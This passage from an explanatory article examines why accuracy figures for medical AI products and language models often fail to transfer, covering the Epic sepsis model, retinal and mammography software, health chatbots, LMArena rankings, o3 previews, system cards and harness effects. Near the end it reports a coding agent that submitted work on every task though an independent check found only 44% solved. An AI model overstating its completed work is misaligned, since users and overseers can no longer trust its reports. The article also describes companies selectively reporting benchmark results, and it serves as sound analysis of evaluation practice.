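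Epic disputed the study in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" configuration with a low threshold and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

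The complaint about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and the AUC would not have changed. The hospital also used this setting in practice. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh as saying that it alerts at a score of 6. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but the model raised alerts in about 38 stays for each of them. Epic's point about tuning is fairer, though it also means that hospitals that skip the tuning can't rely on Epic's figures.

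Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both findings can be true, because a mediocre model may still help if staff respond well to its alerts. To get the same benefit, another hospital would have to copy that response as well as the software.

In a later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients, the AUC depended heavily on which predictions the researchers counted. It was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole stay, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model partly detects clinicians' suspicions,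 which show up in the record as tests and treatments.

Results also varied between hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where an early warning could be especially useful.

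### The second version

Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, and this time a validation study supported the company's reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

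Even hospitals with the new version can't assume these results apply to them. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a completed blood count, because Epic says its scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and if they count as missed, the model's sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%.

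All four health systems had tuned the new version on their own past patients, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it untuned at three hospitals near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 by the usual method, which uses one score per stay, either the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed it, the highest of the whole stay. It was 0.62 by a second method, which checks every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours.

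The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences, because alerts arrive one at a time. At a threshold of 25, it gave 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the first method. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting the system for eight hours after each alert, a common remedy for too many alerts. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later, correct one. Wong and colleagues had recommended muting to reduce alerts, so a hospital that follows this advice should check how many useful warnings it loses.

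| Source | Version | Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figure | 1 | Up to the clinician's intervention | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | Before a clinician acted | 0.63 |
| Michigan, 2024 | 1 | Whole stay | 0.87 |
| Michigan, 2024 | 1 | Before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | Before sepsis, one score per stay | 0.65–0.84 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, tuned | Before sepsis, one score per stay | 0.82–0.92 |
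| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | Before sepsis, one score per stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, untuned | Every hour | 0.62 |

### Products that do the same job

The sepsis figures all describe one company's model. Accuracy can vary even more when the product also changes. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is a good test case because many companies sell software that screens for it in photographs of the eye.

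*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven such algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were in clinical use or had regulatory approval. Measured against the original diagnoses from the veterans' hospitals, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. On a sample of the images that experts regraded, only one algorithm matched the hospitals' graders on both measures. Another missed about a quarter of the patients with the most advanced disease, all of whom the human graders had caught.

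A buyer can't use these results to choose a product, because the researchers had agreed to identify the algorithms only as A to G. One of the seven had FDA approval, but readers can't tell whether it was the best or the worst. The researchers invited 23 companies and only five took part, so the range of results across the whole market may be even wider.

A newer test in London did name the products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues compared eight systems on about 200,000 screening visits. The systems' sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for disease that needs a referral, and was at least 95.8% for the most advanced disease. They differed much more in false alarms. Of 1,000 patients with no sign of retinopathy, the system with the fewest false alarms would have sent 43 to a human grader, and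 the one with the most would have sent 614. A very sensitive system could therefore save a health service little staff time.

The American study counted even mild retinopathy as disease, while the London study counted only cases serious enough to refer, so the higher sensitivities in London don't show that the technology improved after 2021. Three companies took part in both tests, but the American labels make it impossible to compare their results.

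Pooled figures hide this variation. *From validation to public health impact* cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a combined sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% among images good enough to grade. An individual product may be more or less accurate than these averages, and the share of images that can be graded can differ between sites. In the veterans' test, human graders could not grade the images from 16% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely used drops to widen patients' pupils.

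Chest X-ray software varies even more. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of seven companies' products on the same 5,235 patients, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. The study's lead author, Ahmed Maiter, and his colleagues warned that without such comparisons hospitals risk choosing inferior devices, according to AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*.

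The leading products for breast screening may be closer together in accuracy. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, measured an AUC of 0.928 for the current version of Transpara, a Dutch company's program, on Norwegian mammograms. They noted that two other commercial systems had scored 0.928 and 0.921 in earlier studies of the same screening programme. The comparison is only approximate because the studies did not use identical sets of mammograms.

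The newest comparison of commercial mammography systems appeared in June 2026. Sarah Hickman and colleagues ran three products on 88,963 Swedish examinations to see whether the products' scores rise in the ten years before a diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *AI systems can potentially flag breast cancer years before diagnosis* (2026). They concluded that the products could potentially flag early signs of cancer. HealthDay identifies the products only as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3. In an earlier Swedish comparison of three products, the makers asked to remain anonymous, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists, AI make a great team in screening mammo*.

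### The MASAI trial and the claims that rest on it

Few medical AI products have been tested in a large randomised trial, but breast screening software has. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in Sweden's public programme to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, Transpara version 1.7 scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, then one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists in this second group could see the software's findings.

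The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. In the latest results, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. This difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI.

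*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, includes these later results and states that the MASAI trial "confirms the role of artificial intelligence-supported reading in the future of screening mammography". But MASAI tested one version of one product in one country, and at least one radiologist read every image. The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve screening, but it gives much less support to any particular rival product.

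Other papers have cited the MASAI trial in support of procedures it did not test. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* cites MASAI to support AI screening, but in one of the strategies it models, the software makes the initial decision without a human reader. By contrast, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* names the product and explains how MASAI used it before discussing its own, different procedure.

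People were applying one product's accuracy figures to others before the MASAI trial. In its practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging supports the use of AI by citing one unnamed model that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets. The model was apparently Transpara 1.4.0, since AuntMinnie's *JNCI* article describes a study of that version with the same numbers of radiologists and datasets.

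### A newer version and a different scanner

A hospital that wants to repeat MASAI's results today would probably install a newer version of Transpara than the trial used. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The AUC was 0.908 with version 1.7 and 0.928 with version 2.1. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%.

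Among the 200 interval cancers, however, the share given the top score hardly changed (45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new). The new version raised 23 of them to the top score and lowered 24 from it. Interval cancers are the better guide to what the software might add, because the radiologists had not caught them. Some would have been invisible on the mammogram, which limits how far any version could improve.

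The update would also increase the workload. Under MASAI's procedure, two radiologists read every examination with a score of 10, and version 2.1 gave that score to 642 more examinations than version 1.7, an increase of about 5%. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the new version may find even more cancers at screening than MASAI did. That is plausible, but their data give no reason to expect fewer interval cancers.

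All the Norwegian mammograms came from one model of Siemens scanner. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a different product, iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of scanner. They chose the single threshold that worked best for all three together:

| Scanner | Share of mammograms flagged | Sensitivity at the common threshold | Sensitivity at the scanner's own threshold |
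|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The overall sensitivity of 83.8% therefore described none of the three scanners well. The software scored Philips images about ten points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. Radiologists caught 33 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images and the software caught only 23, so the images were probably not the problem. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few cancers. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same data they used for testing, so results on new patients would probably be slightly worse.

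A separate threshold for Philips recovered only four of the 12 missed cancers. A hospital can fix a misplaced threshold, but part of the loss came from weaker recognition of cancer, which a hospital can't fix. A glaucoma program shows the same combination. According to *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists*, its sensitivity was 95.6% in the Chinese population that supplied its training images and 33.3% in Britain, while its specificity rose from 92.0% to 97.4%. A stricter threshold would also lower sensitivity and raise specificity, but if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the four figures imply that the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from about 0.99 to 0.86.

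Even good local data may not be enough to set the right threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The system found 54.1% of cancers, and the first radiologist found 43.7%. Both figures are low partly because the study included cancers that appeared later, during 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold.

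### Health chatbots and the people who use them

A chatbot's advice depends partly on the user, because the model receives only what the user types. Language models do very well on medical exams, and a company could easily cite a high exam score as evidence that its chatbot gives the public good advice.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this inference in a randomised study with 1,298 people. Participants read about medical situations from a set of ten and had to say what the condition might be and what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. Some used one of three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used any source they liked.

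The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3% when the researchers gave them the situations directly. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the necessary medical knowledge, but much of it did not reach the users' answers. A user may leave out an important symptom, or may see the right answer among several suggestions and choose another.

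Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures. A developer therefore can't replace real users with a second language model that plays the patient without first showing that the two give similar results. The participants were not ill, however. Someone with real symptoms can answer a follow-up question that a written description doesn't cover, so the loss may be smaller in practice, or larger if the person is frightened or confused.

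People with medical training may lose much less of a model's accuracy when they use it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The students using the model probably knew which details mattered and could judge its answers. A result like this is good evidence for a tool that doctors use, but not for the same model in an app for patients.

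The three models in the public study all came out in 2024, and chatbots have improved a great deal since. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and lose less of its accuracy in conversation, but a higher exam score would not show that it does. Some published evidence concerns even older models. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* tested nurses, doctors and community health workers in Lagos with the free version of ChatGPT-3.5 in March 2024, when the model's training data was about two years old.

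## Ranking a language model that is not the one released

Hospitals could buy most of the products in the previous section, but a language model's published score sometimes comes from a version that nobody outside the company can use.

A company saves many copies of a model while training it, called checkpoints, and can tune each one differently. It may enter one checkpoint on a leaderboard, run safety tests on another and release a third. It may also run a test with far more computing power than it offers customers. These versions usually all go by the same name.

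### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), praised the model's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the leaderboard now called Arena. That rating put the experimental version in second place, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta's sentence was accurate, but it used the experimental version's rating to advertise the released model's value for money.

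Meta described the tested version in small print as "optimized for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had been impressed by its second-place ranking, but he told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head votes, with the questions and answers. The published answers from the experimental version were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons (The Decoder, 2025). The leaderboard has an optional correction, style control, that adjusts ratings for features such as length and formatting. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

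LMArena also added the version that people could download, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. If the two versions' answers differed only in length and formatting, style control, which corrects for both, should have pushed the experimental version much further down. Voters probably also liked its tone, or something else that style control doesn't correct for.

A drop of 30 places sounds worse than it is, because many models have similar ratings. The Decoder pointed out that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick was a decent model, but far from the second best available. It scored 49 on Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind the leader, DeepSeek's V3, at 53. On a test of understanding long stories, it scored only 28.1% at the greatest length, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

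A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He blamed the models' uneven quality on early problems with the services running them. Neither said in these replies why Meta promoted the released model with the other version's rating.

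The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand. Meta had already disclosed that it used a different model for LMArena.

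Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. LMArena promised to tighten them, but in mid-2025 its *Chatbot Arena Policy* still did not require the tested and released models to be the same. By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* included this requirement. A company that wants a rating before the official release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the released model.

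The written confirmation is only the company's word, much like the assurance NIST said CBP and NEC would have to give about their software. But Arena also marks these ratings as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. A gap as large as Maverick's would quickly show up in those votes.

### What private testing adds to a rating

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied the private testing that preceded Maverick's release. A company submits several unreleased variants to the leaderboard, each under an anonymous label, and users vote on them as usual. The company sees the ratings privately and chooses which variant to release, and the other variants' ratings stay unpublished.

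The researchers sampled about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and attributed the anonymous models to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. They also found 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image tasks, which brought its total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

Singh and colleagues' estimate of the score gained is much less solid. In one place they give about 100 points for testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points for testing 20. Both figures come from simulations of picking the best of many variants, and the result depends on how much the variants differ. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. LMArena correctly objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers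 had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Neither figure measures what any real company gained.

The team's experiments on the live leaderboard are better evidence. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they entered one of its models twice without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

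LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is noise. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher rating gains a few places from that noise. LMArena put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead implies about a 52% chance of beating a model that is actually equally good.

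In Cohere's experiments, neighbouring models were a little under four points apart. At that spacing, the 30 places between the two versions of Maverick would amount to slightly more than 100 points. By LMArena's estimate, luck in private testing explains about a tenth of that gap. The experimental Maverick really was better at winning votes, but people who downloaded the released version did not get that model.

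LMArena also argued that any sizeable gain in rating must come from real improvements to the model, and that helping companies find their best variant is good. This is reasonable if the company then releases that variant, but the improvement may still be narrow. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the leaderboard's style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that a language model, rather than people, judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how many rating points such training would gain.

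The two sides also disagreed about whether the system was fair. The researchers believed only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could take part, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models that year. But it promised to state "explicitly" that companies may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

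Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard publish every private rating and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Willison complained that the leaderboard's first reply did not address companies publishing only their best result. Arena has adopted neither recommendation, so companies can still test multiple variants, withdraw any of them and keep the ratings private. However, the preliminary label now covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, whereas in 2025 LMArena planned to label a model only if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once.

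### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced scores for o3 in December 2024, four months before it released a model with that name. Two of the tests were ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and were then hard for AI, and FrontierMath, a set of original research-level mathematics problems. The released model did much worse on both:

| Test | Date | Model | Computing | Score |
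|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | Preview | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Dec 2024 | Preview | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Apr 2025 | Released | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Apr 2025 | Released | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Dec 2024 | Preview | "Aggressive" settings | Over 25% |
| FrontierMath | Apr 2025 | Released | Epoch AI's settings | About 10% |

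The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, ran both rounds of the test on its semi-private set of 100 puzzles, so a change of test set does not explain the fall. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the foundation the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the foundation had not tested a preview without that training, so the training's effect is unknown.

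The computing budget had changed too. OpenAI said that the released model did not offer the preview's level of computing. Using later prices, the foundation estimated the cost of the two December runs at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. The more expensive run used 172 times as much computing and scored 12 points higher. In April, moving from low to medium effort also added 12 points, and on a harder set of puzzles this step only about doubled the cost. Extra computing seems to help most when there is little of it, so a smaller budget could account for much of the fall. Measuring how much would require running both models on the same budget, and outsiders can't run the preview.

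High effort might have narrowed the gap, but at that setting the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of them right, which looks close to the December scores. But these puzzles tended to be easier, so the 82% probably overstates what the model could do. Counting the other 63 as failures gives a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model returned too few answers.

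The FrontierMath test set may also have changed. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, published the independent results on 18 April, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Epoch used an updated version of the problems. It also quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

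A second figure that OpenAI published in December is the best clue to the cause of the gap. Dataconomy reports that this lower-bound score matched Epoch's 10%, and that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings". If the lower figure came from the same preview with less computing, the difference in computing could explain the entire gap, and the change of model may not have lowered the score on this test.

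OpenAI also had unusual access to the questions. It commissioned 300 of them and could see the solutions to all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This is a good reason to want separate results for the 50 problems whose solutions no developer has, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions.

The test set changed again, which complicates comparisons with newer models. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the benchmark. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% that September for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on the hardest tier of the revised set. The improvement since o3 is obviously enormous, but the difference between the two scores does not measure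 it.

### Safety tests on an earlier checkpoint

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card that reports tests of the model's dangerous abilities and its refusals of harmful requests. They run many of these tests while still adjusting the model, so some results can come from an earlier checkpoint.

This happened with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi quotes a commentator who noticed that o1 did worse in many ways than the older o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of these benchmarks on the release version.

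The *Scope of testing* section of OpenAI's o1 system card lists two checkpoints, a near-final one and the one released on 5 December. OpenAI wrote that both had the same base model, that the later changes were incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and that its earlier frontier testing still applied.

This argument is fairly convincing for knowledge, because a model won't learn much biology from extra practice at formatting. It is weaker for refusals, since companies often train those in the same late stage, and a model that gets better at following instructions may also comply with more harmful ones. Rerunning a sample of the safety tests on the final version would show whether this had happened.

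In February 2025 OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* again cautioned that figures for the production model "may vary slightly" because of system updates, final parameters and other factors. A slight difference matters more when a model is close to a safety threshold. That April, OpenAI judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" threshold for biological and chemical, cybersecurity or self-improvement capabilities. Testing a near-final checkpoint gives good enough evidence if the model is far below such a threshold, but if it is just below, the final version needs its own test.

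Differences that a company considers small can be large in proportion. In September 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". Around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and then back. The drop was only about two percentage points, but it halved the rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that Astra's system card gave "barely any details" about this test and left out even the number of questions. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much of such a change is noise.

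Sometimes the system card covers a different model. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. This evidence doesn't establish the title's claim, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. But if Pro was more capable than Thinking, tests of Thinking would tend to understate Pro's capabilities, including dangerous ones.

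A company can also narrow the range of versions it promises to test. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company should have been clearer that it had backed off a commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Adler accepted that people can disagree about whether such tests are needed, according to CyberScoop.

### Results from systems the public cannot use

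A company can sell a model without offering the configuration that produced its score. During the Astra launch, OpenAI raised the score of its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It later told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, and that it was considering a return to 5.5%. The higher score hurt Astra's marketing by making its lead look smaller, but a Sol customer who relied on it would have expected about twice the performance that the 5.5% score indicated.

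Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, depended heavily on the harness, which is the set of tools a model can use during a test. The foundation measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Customers can use Astra, but they can expect a score near 99.9% only with a comparable harness.

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. A proof is an unusual test result because it is correct or incorrect regardless of which model wrote it or how much computing that took. A correct proof shows that the company has a system that can find such a proof, but a set of proofs does not show how often the system fails. A company that solves 50 problems out of 60 and one that solves 50 out of 1,000 can publish the same 50 papers.

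The usefulness of such a result depends on who is using it. A government assessing what a laboratory can do needs evidence about its unreleased models, because testing only the public ones would underestimate the laboratory. A university choosing a subscription for its mathematicians needs evidence about the model it will get. Results from unreleased models may help it guess what will be on sale later, since public models now far surpass the o3 preview in mathematics. But a customer who expected the released o3 to match the preview's scores in April 2025 would have been badly disappointed.

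The university could give the released model the same problems, with a fixed number of attempts and no access to the published solutions. It would have to do this soon, because a later version may be trained on the solutions.

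## Changing a language model's settings and servers after the test

A customer can get different results from a tester even when both use exactly the same model. The customer may choose less reasoning effort, connect different tools, or buy access from a company that runs the model on its own servers.

### The cost of a top score

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, higher than any other model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles the index from nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. The model earned this score at its maximum reasoning effort, where each task took 44.1 minutes and cost $26.54 on average, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A company running 10,000 of these tasks a month would pay about $265,000.

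The score of 65 doesn't apply to the many customers who will choose a lower setting. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) judges the model worthwhile only at high effort and less effective at medium and low. The drop can be large. OpenAI's released o3 scored 12 points lower on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort than at medium.

A lower effort setting can still be the better purchase. Artificial Analysis compares each effort level with other models as if it were a separate product. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026, no cheaper model matched its score at each effort level. A customer who chooses the low setting for its price should cite the score for that setting.

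Readers of academic papers often can't tell which setting produced a score. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Only 2.2% of abstracts stated this.

### Updates to the model and to the test

GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days and scored four points higher on the Intelligence Index, so anyone still citing the older model's score was understating what OpenAI offered. Updates can also make a model worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, gained two points on the Index but lost three on a separate coding index, with the same surrounding software and at maximum effort. Most of the loss came from a 14-point drop on one test, where the new version left out key facts more often. A software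 company that upgraded for the better overall score could have got a worse coding assistant.

A model's score can change because the test changed, even if the model stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Index in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and 57 in late October. By then Artificial Analysis (2026) had added two tests to the Index, upgraded three and removed three others.

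Such revisions can also change the gap between two models' scores. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score. By 29 September, Astra was six points ahead, based on the differences that Artificial Analysis reported. The firm had probably revised the tests in between, although OpenAI may also have changed how it ran one of the models. A buyer who compares one model's September score with another's October score could easily choose the wrong model.

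### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points. Because both scores belong to the same model, the gap shows unusually clearly how much a harness can add. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the higher score.

The announcement also says that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had updated its harness, Codex, at the same time, so the figure combines improvements in the model and the harness. A customer who runs Astra in different software will get the speed-up from the model but may not get the rest.

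Rankings of coding models have a similar problem. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a coding score of 67 in Codex, about the same as Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model ran in its maker's software, so their similar scores don't show that they would perform equally well in the same software. Many customers will use the models in other software. For example, the makers of Devin, a coding agent, added Astra to their own software the day it launched.

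A tester can remove this difference by running every model in one harness. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a set of questions about scientific images, every model had the same tools for running code and inspecting pictures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, but Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often per task. A company that limits tool use to save money would probably reduce Claude's score more than GPT's.

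The effects of instructions and other settings are harder to isolate. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), who found that changing the prompt format, random seed or hardware could change the ranking of the leading models on mathematical reasoning. They also cite the evaluation group METR, which found that on some agent tasks, how testers ran a model mattered much more than which version they ran.

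Their own estimates show how easily the causes get mixed up. They suggest that an agent keeps 53% of its performance when it moves to a simpler scaffold, the software that organises its work. But in the published scores behind this figure, the model also changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accounts for some of the loss.

Several small losses can combine into a large one. If nine settings each reduce performance by 5%, and the effects are independent, 0.95⁹ or 63% of the original performance remains. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real settings interact, so one can partly make up for another. Customers therefore have to test a new configuration as a whole rather than calculate its performance by multiplying published effects.

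This is also the main argument of *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of about 300 works and case records. Jarmak concludes that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system, and that improving one part often doesn't improve the finished work. Recorded success rates can also be misleading. In one set of trials, a model submitted work every time, so counting submissions as successes would have given it a perfect score, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

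### Right once or right every time

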